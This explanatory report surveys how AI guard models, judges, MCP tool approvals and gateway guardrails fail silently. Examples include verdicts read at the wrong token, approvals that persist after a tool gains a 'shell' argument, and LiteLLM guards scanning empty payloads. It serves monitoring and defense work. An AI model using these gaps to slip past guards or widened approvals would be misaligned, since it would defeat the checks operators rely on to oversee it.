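Another default in the same project corrupted the reference labels. A program converted contract reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses then appeared to be wrong, and the automatic rewriting removed the tax rules from its instructions.

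### The right label in the wrong position

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, found a misreading in a test of two real, openly available guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They compared the probabilities each model gave to its safe and unsafe labels at the position where the verdict should appear, without waiting for the model to write it, and counted a block if "unsafe" scored higher.

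One of the models writes two line breaks before its verdict. When the researchers read the probabilities at the first position, they measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. With invented numbers, the model might give these probabilities:

| Position | "safe" | "unsafe" | Sum | Result of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token | 0.000005 | 0.000002 | 0.000007 | safe |
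| Verdict token | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | unsafe |

The comparison always produces a winner, even when the model was about to write neither word. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the sum of the two probabilities for every run and treat a value well away from 1 as a format failure, so a numerical parser can return a third result besides the two labels. They also had to include the leading space in each label, because the model's vocabulary has separate tokens for a word with and without that space.

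IBM's sample code for version 3.1 has a similar weakness. Alongside the label, it calculates a probability of risk by dividing the probability of "yes" by the sum for "yes" and "no". This discards the size of the sum. The code starts both values at 10⁻⁵⁰ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so if neither word is among the 20 likeliest tokens at any position it examines, the result is

10⁻⁵⁰ / (10⁻⁵⁰ + 10⁻⁵⁰) = 0.5.

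A guard that blocks above 0.8 would allow the request. The label beside that number would normally be "Failed", but a program that reads only the number would miss it.

### Replies that contain no usable verdict

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists common ways a judge fails to give a readable score from 1 to 10. It may write "high", give a range such as "7–8", choose a number off the scale, or reach its length limit before giving the score. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable because the verdict came last and long replies hit a 4,096-token limit before reaching it.

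SentGuard and YuFeng-XGuard avoid this by putting the verdict first. But the order can affect the verdict. When Wahi made the code judge explain its rating before giving it, exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, with no change to the rubric. A developer who puts the explanation first to get a better verdict has to allow a reply long enough to include the verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* kept the explanation first and switched to constrained output, in which the model can write only replies that fit a schema.

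In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) asked models to grade how safely chatbots handled conversations about mental health, giving their reasoning first and then scores in JSON. Three openly available models often failed to produce readable judgments. Llama 3.1 8B produced them for 22% of the items, Mistral Nemo for 47% and Gemma 2 9B for 56%. An average of the readable judgments would therefore cover only an unknown selection of the conversations.

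As a judge, Qwen3 14B wrote clean JSON but caught only about 2% of the unsafe answers, because it scored almost everything 4 or 5. If the researchers had chosen the judge with the fewest parsing errors, they could have picked one that missed nearly all the unsafe answers.

Keeman and Keeman then trained their own judge and hit two more failures. The first version stopped after the six numerical scores and left out the last field, which was meant to flag a crisis. Its agreement with the target on crises fell from 0.65 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. During the same training, it got better at catching unsafe answers in general, so an overall score could have hidden the loss. Moving the field away from the end fixed the problem. Later, compressing the model to 4-bit numbers cut off about 16% of its replies in the middle of the JSON, although the schema hadn't changed.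 With 8-bit numbers, 99.7% of the replies were clean.

A count of parsing errors also misses replies that parse correctly but contain no verdict. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports judges that returned valid but empty JSON. A parser has to check for a verdict as well as for correct syntax.

### How to count unreadable verdicts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts an unreadable judgment as a safety failure by the model under test. This prevents a broken judge from making a dangerous model look safe, but it also means the failure rate mixes the model's behaviour with the judge's formatting.

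Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 answers from each of two models, A and B. Only 900 of its judgments for model A are readable, and these include 45 failures. All 1,000 of its judgments for model B are readable, and these include 90 failures.

| Treatment of unreadable judgments | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 14.5% | 9% |
| Leave out | 5% | 9% |
| Count as passes | 4.5% | 9% |

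Model A looks worse than model B under the first rule and better under the other two. The choice of rule made no difference in Broadwater's own experiments, because none of the 72,620 judgments was unreadable. The parser helped by removing stray formatting, accepting variant field names and searching the text for a known label before treating a judgment as unreadable.

Leaving out unreadable judgments assumes that they resemble the rest, which may not be true, especially in safety tests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes how Claude, acting as the judge, refused to score two of six safety questions for every model, whatever the model had answered. The report still showed a safety average, based on the other four questions. Because the refusals depended on the subject of the question, the average left out some of the most sensitive material.

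A fixed default verdict isn't much better. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) examines models that decide whether a piece of code has a security flaw. About 5,200 of their replies had no verdict line, so three other language models read the full text of each one. These models labeled 44% to 57% of the replies "vulnerable" and nearly all the rest "not vulnerable", so either default would have contradicted them about half the time.

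An evaluator can avoid choosing how to count unreadable replies by reporting a range. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often a judge changes its verdict when the researchers reword the safety policy. For one judge, 153 of 735 comparisons were unreadable. The study gives one figure that excludes these and another that counts them all as changed verdicts. The true lower limit, which counts them all as unchanged, is slightly below the first figure, but the range still shows how much the result depends on unreadable replies.

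A guard has to act on each request, so it can't report a range. Its operator can still count unreadable verdicts separately from blocks. If both go into the same total, a broken parser looks like a wave of attacks.

### Correct answers in a new shape

Parsers can also reject good work. In Wahi's project, one rewritten prompt asked an agent for a list of findings, but the scoring program expected a single JSON object. The agent returned valid JSON with correct classifications. Depending on how the surrounding code handled errors, the scoring program either crashed and stopped the run or gave the agent 0%. The 0% score led the system to undo a harmless change. The crash was the better outcome, because a score of 0% looks like a valid result from a bad agent.

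The best-known example dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 50 programming problems. They submitted each reply unchanged to an automatic checker, and the share that passed fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put code fences around its programs. These marks make a chat window display text as code, but they are a syntax error in a program file. Many readers took the result as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but the test could show only that software which ran GPT-4's replies directly would have broken after the update.

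A more tolerant parser would have removed the fences. The vulnerability study found that parsing failed on three output formats, and that more tolerant parsing changed the models' scores by 0.03 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each extra rule for recovering an answer can also produce a verdict the judge never gave. *SLMJury* (2026) uses a parser that tries six methods in turn, from looking for a verdict in a marked box to taking the last appearance of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the reply. The parser doesn't mistake "incorrect" for "correct", but its last method would read "I cannot call this correct" as a pass. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests judges on mathematical proofs, has a stricter rule for its simplest format and accepts a reply only if it is exactly one of two words. Some sound judgments will fail that test, but they will appear in the failure count instead of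 being recorded as the wrong verdict.

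## What release histories of agent tools show about approvals

Approving every tool call an agent proposes is tedious, so many clients (the programs that connect an agent to its tools) let people approve a tool once and apply that approval to later calls. But developers can change the tool after it is approved. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

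### What an approval covers

The model uses an MCP tool's name, description and input schema, which lists the arguments, to decide how to call the tool. A person who approves the tool relies on the same information, or on the part of it that the client displays. Many companies also write policies, or rules that check the arguments of each call. For example, a policy might allow a file tool to open only one folder.

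The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that servers notify subscribed clients when their list of tools changes. It doesn't require a client to ask for approval again after a change.

The public MCP registry can't fill this gap because it doesn't store tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 72,606 version records in the registry and found none. The records contain each server's description, packages and network addresses. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had a change in the meaning or destination of one of these while every identifier stayed the same. In most cases the description had changed, perhaps only to correct a spelling mistake. But 370 servers had an address that moved to a different host. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine migrations,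 though neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

### One more argument

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, compare two of its releases:

```
execute_command, version 0.1.34
    command       text
    timeout_ms    number
    (no other fields)

execute_command, version 0.1.35
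    command       text
    timeout_ms    number
    shell         any text
```

Every call that was valid in the old version is still valid in the new one, so by the usual standard the release is backward-compatible. But suppose a company has a policy that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and the policy was written for one interpreter (the program that reads a command line and carries it out), such as Bash. The agent can now choose the interpreter through a second field, but the policy still reads only `command`. A semicolon separates two commands in Bash but not in the Windows command prompt, so a policy that splits each line at the semicolons may check the wrong pieces. It still returns "allow" because it recognizes the text in `command`.

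Compatibility and approval need opposite tests. Let *V*(*S*) be the set of calls that a schema *S* accepts. A change from *S* to *S′* is backward-compatible if

*V*(*S*) ⊆ *V*(*S′*),

so that nothing that used to work stops working. An old approval covers every call the new schema accepts only if

*V*(*S′*) ⊆ *V*(*S*),

so that nothing new has become possible. An added optional argument normally passes the first test and fails the second. If a developer makes an optional argument compulsory, the change fails the first test, but the agent gains no new kind of call.

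Ameur and colleagues apply the second test to each argument separately, including when a call omits it. An omitted argument takes its declared default or, if it has none, a special value that means "the server decides". In version 0.1.34, `shell` could have only that special value. In 0.1.35 it can also be any string, so their rule suspends the tool and requires new approval. The rule does this whenever any argument gains a possible value, unless the client's operator has marked that argument as harmless.

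### What clients do when a schema widens

In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, software libraries and scanners. They ran four against a test server that widened a tool's schema mid-session, read the source code of one, and relied on documentation for the other three. They found no test result, code or documentation that showed any of the eight asking for approval again when a schema widened, though the evidence for two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, was too limited to tell whether they do.

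The official TypeScript and Python libraries used the new definition without warning. VS Code stores approvals under an identifier made from the tool's name, so an approval remains valid however the schema changes. Claude Code's permission rules also match tool names, according to its documentation. Vercel's library has a check that reports changed tools, but developers have to switch it on. The scanner mcp-scan compared only a fingerprint of each tool's description, so it gave no warning when the schema widened and the description stayed the same.

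ChatGPT, which wasn't in the survey, is stricter for company workspaces. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, approval freezes a snapshot of the server's tools and inputs. An administrator must review later changes, shown as a comparison with the old version, before they take effect. If the live server no longer matches the snapshot, calls can fail, and the administrator gets no notification. Published plugins work in a similar way. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* on OpenAI's forum, jbrodriguez reported that a small change to one tool description never reached users. The reply explained that this was expected and the change needed a new submission and review.

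Microsoft made the opposite choice for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. When a server's developers change a tool, Microsoft says, Copilot Studio "dynamically reflects these changes" so users always have the latest version. Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* describes a setting that makes newly added tools start switched off. But `execute_command` with a `shell` argument isn't a new tool, so this setting probably wouldn't stop it.

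In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an agent's tool list used to be fixed when the agent was published, and an update took days to weeks. Microsoft is now introducing a system that finds new and modified tools as the agent runs and automatically checks each one before activating it. The system checks for violations of Microsoft's responsible AI rules and for instructions planted to mislead the model. A tool update that adds an accurately described `shell` argument might well pass both checks.

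### Three rules for asking again

To find out how often a client would interrupt people if it asked for approval again, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases, published between January 2025 and September 2026, of 39 public servers and requested the list of tools from each. Between consecutive releases in the sample, the input schema of an existing tool changed 1,197 times. Of these changes, 580 were backward-compatible, and 412 of the 580 allowed some value that the old schema didn't.

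The table shows how many questions three possible rules would have asked.

| Schema change | Number | Accept compatible changes | Re-ask on any schema change | Re-ask when permissions may widen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every old call stays valid | 580 | 0 | 580 | 421 |
| Some old calls fail, or the checker can't tell | 617 | 617 | 617 | 223 |
| All questions | 1,197 | 617 | 1,197 | 645 |

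The last column is split by subtracting the changes that the widening rule accepted silently. One question is left over, probably about a tool whose safety hints had changed but whose schema hadn't.

The first and third rules produce similar totals, 617 and 645, but only 223 questions are common to both. The compatibility rule's other 394 questions are about changes, such as a newly compulsory argument, that give the agent nothing new by the widening rule's test. These changes can break an application, but they don't make an old approval too broad. The compatibility rule also allows all 412 compatible widenings, including the `shell` argument, without raising a question.

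Asking for approval again after any schema change also catches all 412, and it is much simpler to build. The client stores a fingerprint of the approved schema and compares it with the current one. This method produces 1,197 questions, nearly half of them about changes that add no permission. Including titles and descriptions in the fingerprint raises the number to 2,004. Descriptions matter because the model reads them, and a new one can lead it to use the tool differently. But a person who has to approve hundreds of wording changes may stop reading them.

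The widening rule triggers fewer approval requests partly because it ignores some changes that could matter. If a developer rewrites what a tool does and makes one argument compulsory in the same release, the widening rule keeps the approval because the schema has narrowed, whereas the fingerprint would have changed. None of the three rules can detect a change in behaviour if the schema stays the same.

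The widening rule is also harder to implement correctly. No algorithm can decide for every pair of JSON schemas whether one accepts everything the other does. The library that Ameur and colleagues started from wrongly passed 37 of 314 generated pairs in which the new schema allowed something extra. They corrected one cause and added a random search for counterexamples. An earlier version of their own rule had silently accepted 27 of 330 widening changes in a benchmark, mostly because it didn't cover the removal of required arguments or arguments with defaults. The test they had used to audit the real releases had the same gap, so it couldn't have exposed the mistake. The corrected rule caught all 330 changes and every widening change in a second generated set.

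These figures cover only tools that people had already approved. Developers also added 907 tools in the same releases, and every rule requires approval for those.

### How few servers made the dangerous changes

Most of the 412 widenings were probably harmless, because even a new page limit or search filter counts as one. The more worrying ones involve arguments that control what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. For example, the web-scraping server Firecrawl added a `webhookUrl` argument, and a GitLab server added `target_project_id`.

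Ameur and colleagues first searched for such arguments by name and found 84 compatible changes that added or widened one. Two of them then labelled arguments separately, without seeing the search results, and the third settled disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and found ten that the search had missed, for a total of at least 76, or 13% of the compatible changes.

The 84 flagged changes came from only six servers, all third-party; the official reference servers had none. Two servers accounted for 62 of the changes. One automates mobile devices and added two arguments for local file paths to 37 of its tools. The other tracks software errors and added a regional address to 15 of its tools. A user of the mobile server would have encountered 42 flagged changes in 21 months, though a client could reasonably combine many of those into a single question.

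The sample consisted of the official servers and the most downloaded third-party ones from one package index, so it can't show how common such changes are among MCP servers in general. The result also depends heavily on which servers in the sample are included. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the 39 servers at random, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%.

Asking only about arguments with suspicious names would cut the 645 questions to 413, but the name search missed at least 40% of the arguments that the researchers judged dangerous, including one called `saveScript`. If users are asked about everything, though, they may see mostly questions about page limits and approve a `shell` argument out of habit. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that this could still happen with 645 questions, and they haven't tested how real users respond.

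### An omitted field that changed its meaning

An argument can also matter when a request omits it. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server both accept a request to create a repository when the request gives only the repository's name. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found that 1.3.0 makes the repository public, while 1.4.0 makes it private.

GitHub's change made the tool safer, but it creates a risk when the model reads the definition from 1.4.0, leaves out `private` because private is now the default, and the call reaches a machine that still runs 1.3.0. This can happen during a gradual update or after an operator goes back to the old release. Kim and Kang call it *schema-epoch drift*, where one version of a tool shapes the call and another executes it, giving the same text a different security effect. They put two old and two new copies of the server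 behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among machines. Every call formed for the new version that reached an old copy was a request for a public repository. Local recorders captured the requests, so the experiment created no real repositories. It doesn't show how often this happens to actual users.

A tool can change while a call waits for approval. In another test, with an invented tool, a model proposed a call without naming a recipient, which was safe under the tool definition it had read. While the call waited, the server switched to a different default recipient. The client sent the original arguments unchanged, so anyone who approved the call would have read exactly the text that was sent. All 12 calls held in this way went to the new recipient.

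Caching can cause a similar mismatch. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, clients may store a tool list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This saves traffic, but a client may then form calls from a definition that the server has already replaced.

A client that compares input schemas will notice a changed default only if the schema states it, and often the default is in the description or the server's code instead. Kim and Kang also found two cases in which the relevant definition hadn't changed. An older release of DBHub, a database server, let a call change the database even though the operator had switched on read-only mode. A later release rejected the same call. An older release of the reference server for Git created a file in response to an argument that a later release refuses. Both changes were improvements, so an operator who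 had stayed on the old release for stability would have kept the fault.

ChatGPT's frozen snapshot has the same limit. It freezes what the administrator reviewed and which calls the model can make, but not the code that handles those calls, which runs on someone else's server.

Kim and Kang compared four policies for handling calls that have already been approved when a release is withdrawn. They took six calls formed and approved under version 1.4.0 of the GitHub server, three with `private: true` and three without the field. They then withdrew 1.4.0, leaving only 1.3.0 available.

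| Policy | `private: true` stated | `private` omitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run only on the exact release | 0 of 3 run | 0 of 3 run |
| Reject the other release entirely | 0 of 3 run | 0 of 3 run |
| Accept the other release entirely | 3 of 3 run, all private | 3 of 3 run, all public |
| Check each call against the other release | 3 of 3 run, all private | 0 of 3 run |

Checking each call gives the best result because a release can be safe for some calls and unsafe for others. But it takes much more preparation, since somebody has to write and review a profile of each tool's relevant source code, listing the effects a call can have. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles and tried them on 32 releases. The profiles handled 29 without changes. In the other three, DBHub's developers had moved the relevant code, and the system flagged the releases for manual review. Kim and Kang chose releases around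 known changes, so this result is weak evidence of how long a profile would last in ordinary use.

A much simpler precaution for this field is to have the agent always send `private: true` explicitly. In the load-balancer test, that kept the repository private whichever version handled the request. This works only for defaults that someone has already recognised as important.

### Changes under the same version number

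Recording the version number with the approval would catch the GitHub case, where the two releases have different numbers, but it would miss changes in behavior that come without a new version number. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers answered a fixed set of inputs, then sent the same inputs eleven more times over eleven weeks. The servers' version numbers never changed, but seven tools gave answers that differed from the recordings by more than their usual variation.

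Three of the seven report the weather, so their answers should change. A fourth recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers gradually drifted from the recordings, reaching the maximum distance after 55 days, probably because the service it consults changed. For the other three, only the wording of error messages changed, after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. These servers depend on a library that checks inputs, and their shared development kit accepts a range of releases of that library spanning two major versions. The reinstallation apparently brought in a different release, but the researchers hadn't recorded the earlier one.

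The seven cases show that a tool's output can change even when its version number stays the same. A guard that recognises errors by their wording could therefore have stopped recognising them after the reinstallation. No tool gained new powers and nothing points to malice, so the cases don't show that approved tools become dangerous.

ProbeID uses the same recordings to check whether an approved tool has changed. When an operator approves a tool, ProbeID stores the tool's answers to a set of test inputs. Later it sends a secret selection of those inputs again and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much. Chen and colleagues tried this on 16 agent tasks after replacing some tools with altered copies whose definitions looked identical. Without the check, 15 tasks received at least one wrong value from a tool; with it, nine did. The agents' measured success rate was 100% in both cases,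 so an operator who watched only completed tasks would not have noticed the wrong values.

All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test inputs never reached the altered behaviour. One tool works on a named table of numbers that must already exist. The automatically generated inputs named tables that nobody had created, so the genuine tool and the altered copy returned the same error, and repeating the inputs would not have revealed the difference.

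On the real servers, the check refused only three of the seven changed tools at one fixed setting. Three of the four it accepted had just one stored input each, which was too little evidence for the check to refuse them at that threshold. Thorough checking took about 500 calls per decision in the agent experiment. A tool that writes or deletes data needs a separate copy for testing, since the test calls would otherwise have real effects. A tool that returned the right answers while sending the user's data elsewhere would pass, because the check compares only answers.

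## Incident reports from deployed filters and gateways

In the summer of 2026, the maintainers of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, fixed a fault almost identical to the one in the invented guard. Operators had switched on text guards for applications that sent requests through OpenAI's Responses interface. According to the release notes for *v1.91.3*, the guards had been "scanning an empty payload" because the code that collects a request's text didn't recognise the types that Responses uses.

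Liao's tests of old software versions can't show whom a fault affected or for how long, but vendor reports sometimes can. LiteLLM's notes list the guards involved but omit most other details about the faults.

### Eight guards and one shared function

LiteLLM lets operators connect guards from many security companies. Several of these integrations extract text using shared helper functions written for Chat Completions. The notes for LiteLLM's *v1.90.4*, which brought the same fix to an older release line, list eight such integrations: AIM, Lakera v2, Cato, Lasso, Repello, IBM, Azure Content Safety and the secret detector in LiteLLM's enterprise edition. If an operator ran two of these guards as a precaution, both would have received the same empty text.

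After the fix, the helpers read parts of type `text`, `input_text` and `output_text` in messages, tool calls and tool results. The guards can now inspect and redact request text on the Responses interface, as they already did on Chat Completions.

The only other change in version 1.91.3 makes failed model calls easier to see in monitoring systems, but it wouldn't have helped here because no call had failed.

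LiteLLM's *Adding Guardrail Support to Endpoints*, a guide for contributors, helps explain how such a gap can stay quiet. Each interface needs its own code to collect the text, pass it to the guard and put any redacted text back. Simplified, the guide's sample code for requests works like this:

```
texts = []
for message in request.messages:
    collect_text(message, texts)
if texts is not empty:
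    checked = guard(texts)
    put_back(request, checked)
return request
```

If the collector finds no text, the request continues without a check. That is reasonable when the request contains no text, but the code can't distinguish that case from a request in an unfamiliar format. An operator who counts calls to the guard might notice a drop. The failures in the eight integrations seem to have been less visible, since their guards still ran but received only empty text.

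The guide also includes a sample test that works much like a canary. A mock guard adds the word "[GUARDRAILED]" to every text it receives, and the test checks that the word appears in the returned request. This confirms both that the text reaches the guard and that the guard's change makes it back into the request. But the sample message is a plain string, so the test would pass even if the collector ignored all message content formatted as a list of parts.

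### When the gap began

Both patch notes refer to pull request 32542, which LiteLLM also lists among the changes in version 1.93.0. The release notes for the previous version, 1.92.0, are dated 11 July 2026, so the fix was probably made around that month.

The start is much harder to find. Three earlier points in the project's history limit the possibilities:

- In version 1.63.11, LiteLLM added the Responses interface as a beta feature. The gap can't be older than that.
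- In October 2025, LiteLLM listed a change that added guards for the Responses interface. An operator who read the list had reason to expect coverage from then on.
- Shortly afterwards, in a test release of version 1.79.0, LiteLLM extended guard support to Responses and several other interfaces through one common function.

The gap after the first promise of coverage lasted about nine months if the eight integrations had never worked on Responses, and less if a later change broke them. The maintainers wrote that the patches "restore" coverage, which suggests that it had once existed. However, a copy of LiteLLM's documentation on another site suggests otherwise for Lakera v2. It lists Chat Completions as the only interface the integration supports and includes Responses among the unsupported ones.

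So Lakera's page had, for some time, documented at least one of the eight gaps as a limit, but someone who read only the October change list could easily have assumed the opposite. In Liao's terms, it is unclear whether the gap was drift in a working check or a new surface the check had never covered.

### What remains unknown about exposure

LiteLLM's notes don't state how many operators combined one of these guards with the Responses interface, whether anything harmful got through, or how the fault was discovered. An operator who kept the text of old requests could estimate their own exposure by running the Responses traffic through the guard again. A log of past verdicts alone would be little help, since a pass on an empty string may look the same as any other pass.

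The harm also depends on what the guard was for. The model may still refuse a manipulative prompt that a guard misses, but it cannot undo the disclosure when a secret detector lets a password through to the model provider.

### Similar faults in the same gateway

Other contributors found related problems in LiteLLM, and not all of them involve missing text.

Anai-Guo (June 2026) reported in *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks* that guards built on one of LiteLLM's general interfaces skipped tool results in Anthropic's format. The collector read the `text` field, but a tool result stores its text in `content`. Files and database rows that an agent fetched could therefore reach the model unchecked.

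The first version of Anai-Guo's repair, written with a coding agent, had a fault of its own. It collected tool results from `content` but wrote the redacted version into a new `text` field:

```
type:     tool_result
content:  "password: hunter2"       (original, unchanged)
text:     "password: [REDACTED]"    (new field)
```

The guard would have detected the password and returned a correct redaction, but the original would have stayed in the request. An automated reviewer flagged this, and Anai-Guo changed the code the same day. A second automated reviewer flagged that tool results would now be checked even for operators who had excluded tool messages from checks, because Anthropic places tool results inside user messages. The repair had no new tests, and the maintainers had not accepted it at the time of this exchange.

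A wrong label caused another failure. Amazon's Bedrock guard can apply different rules to users' text and to the model's answers, such as removing names only from answers. *fix(bedrock_guardrails)*, by shivamrawat1, reports that LiteLLM labelled the answers as input, so the guard received the full text but applied the rules for users' text and took no action. The proposed repair labels the answers as output.

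In 2025, tjtanjin reported in *fix(guardrails): support array-type content in Presidio pre-call hook* that LiteLLM's hook for Presidio, a tool that finds personal data, masked that data only in messages whose content was a plain string. If an application sent the content as a list of text parts, a credit card number went through unmasked. The existing interface allowed both forms, so this could happen without a move to a new one.

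In the other case, Presidio sometimes returned a string, such as an error message, where LiteLLM expected a list of findings. Harshit28j (2026) explained in *fix* that the code then went through the string one character at a time, tried to read each character as a finding, and crashed. The accepted change prevented the crash by treating malformed replies as if Presidio had found nothing, so a broken reply now has the same effect as a clean text. I think this is the most instructive of the five cases, because the programmer made the safety failure harder to see while fixing a real bug.

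The remedy for the hypothetical guard was to compare the number of characters read with the number forwarded. That check would expose some of these faults, but not all.

| Fault | What the guard received | Would a character count expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses interface | Nothing | Yes |
| Tool results in Anthropic's format | The rest of the conversation | Yes |
| Content sent as a list | Only messages written as strings | Yes |
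| Answers labelled as input | The whole answer | No |
| Malformed reply from Presidio | The text, but its reply contained no findings | No |

Version 1.93.0 also included a fix that makes Google's Model Armor guard scan MCP tool calls, and a fix for a "false-COMPLIANT" result. The change list gives only a title for each fix, so the effect on users is unclear.

### Gaps in the documentation

Vendors describe some gaps openly. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* explains that the gateway's output guards need the complete answer, so they don't run on streamed answers. Developers often turn on streaming so that users can start reading sooner. Input guards still run when they do, so part of the protection remains visibly active.

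TrueFoundry's gateway applies no guards to text-to-speech, speech-to-text or realtime requests. A company with a well-tested guard on its chat assistant could add a voice mode and get a second route with no checks. In two of the gateway's three enforcement settings, requests also go through if the guard has an error.

LiteLLM now publishes unusually precise information about *Lakera AI*, one of the eight repaired integrations, because the maintainers tested individual request fields on version 1.110.3. On Responses API requests, the guard screens plain strings and `input_text` parts. It doesn't check the model's answers on that interface, so the July repair restored, or created, protection only for inputs.

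The maintainers also put text that should trigger the guard only in `instructions`, the field for the developer's standing instructions to the model. The integration sends this field to Lakera, but the request still reached the model provider, so the maintainers describe blocking on this field alone as "unverified". The test doesn't show whether Lakera failed to flag the text or LiteLLM failed to act on the flag. Readers would have missed this result if the maintainers had said only that the integration supports Responses.

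Software can also accept a setting that has no effect. Operators can set LiteLLM's Lakera integration to add a warning to the model's instructions when it flags a request, instead of blocking the request. If they also set the guard to run at the same time as the model, there is no reliable moment to add the warning. LiteLLM accepts this combination without an error, logs most flagged requests and sends them on unchanged. Fiddler, whose guard also works with LiteLLM, warns that its guard runs only on requests that name it unless an operator explicitly turns it on by default.

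Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, is stricter about configuration. Its guard service has checkpoints only for input and output. Aleph Alpha says the service rejects a policy written for `tool_output` instead of silently ignoring it, so the operator learns that the policy won't check tool results before relying on it.

Migration can require manual work too. Traefik, which makes another gateway, tells operators in *Adapting AI Middlewares for Responses API* to edit a guard's template so that it extracts the `input` field. LiteLLM passes tool calls to operators' custom guards on only three interfaces.

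The guard's documentation helps here only if the developer making the change reads it. Someone who turns on streaming or switches to the Responses API has little reason to do so.

### One bad file and two proxies

Two versions of the same Cloudflare software received the same bad input, which allows a more direct comparison between loud and silent failures. Cloudflare runs a network that filters traffic on its way to many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning classifier to give every request a *bot score*, which customers can use to block automated visitors. The classifier's software depends on an input file much as an AI guard depends on a schema, although the classifier doesn't monitor a language model.

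The file lists the *features*, or traits of a request, that the classifier uses. A database query generates a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. This worked because the account running the query could see the details of only one database.

On 18 November 2025, at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed database permissions to improve access control. Accounts could now also see a second, underlying database, which contained a table with the same name as the one used to build the classifier's feature file. The query that built the file started returning duplicate columns. According to Cloudflare (2025), the file normally had about 60 features but now had more than 200, exceeding the limit in the proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic. The engineers hadn't changed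 the query, the classifier or the limit.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time. The new proxy had no code to handle an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. The old proxy kept running without errors but couldn't calculate the scores properly, so it gave all traffic a score of zero.

On Cloudflare's scale, a low score means that a request probably came from a bot. Customers who blocked low scores therefore blocked real people as well, while customers who didn't use the score saw no effect. The result depended on the rule each customer had written. With an invented cut-off of 30:

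| Customer's rule | Effect when every score is zero |
| --- | --- |
| Block scores below 30 | Blocks everyone |
| Block scores from 1 to 29 | Blocks nobody |
| Record the score for later analysis | Records every visitor as a likely bot |
| Doesn't use the score | None |

Cloudflare reports the first and last of these effects. The other two follow from the value zero. The first two rules are equivalent when scores are at least 1, so a customer would have had no reason to prefer either.

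The silent failure produced no server errors for Cloudflare to see, but blocked visitors could complain. If the old proxy had filled in a high score instead of zero, every bot would have passed as human, and few people would have been in a position to notice. A default value can therefore determine whether a broken classifier wrongly blocks users or stops protecting them.

Cloudflare quickly detected the errors on the new proxy. Customers' visitors saw the first errors at 11:28, an automated test found the problem at 11:31, and staff opened an incident call at 11:35. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also saw HTTP 500 errors from about 11:30. Cloudflare doesn't report when anyone first noticed the zero scores, or how many real visitors its customers blocked because of them.

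Finding the cause took much longer than detecting the errors. Engineers were rolling out the permissions change gradually, so each new file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the database had run the query. The network recovered and failed again several times, so staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence, which strengthened that suspicion. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

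Before they found the cause, engineers reduced the damage by moving two internal services to an older version of the proxy, which had the same problem but with smaller effects. This was sensible for services that needed to stay available, but it would be more troubling for a safety check, because an operator under pressure to restore service might choose the version that gives wrong verdicts over the one that gives errors.

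Another part of the outage was closer to a silent loss of protection. Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost access to a source of data on the reputation of senders' addresses. It kept processing email but detected spam less accurately, and some checks for newly registered domains didn't trigger. Cloudflare says it saw no critical effect on customers.

An obvious outage can also lead to a silent failure later. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had improvised during the outage, including whether they had a plan to undo their emergency changes. A company that routed its traffic around Cloudflare and never switched back would have a working website but no filter. The questions aren't evidence that any company did this.

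Cloudflare promised to check the configuration files it generates itself as carefully as files from users, and to review how its proxy modules handle errors. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced a wider plan after a second outage on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The company has since built a system called Snapstone that can release configuration files in stages, monitor the network's health and undo a bad release automatically. It would probably catch a crash like the new proxy's, but to catch the old proxy's failure it would also have to treat a sudden run of zero scores as a sign of poor health.

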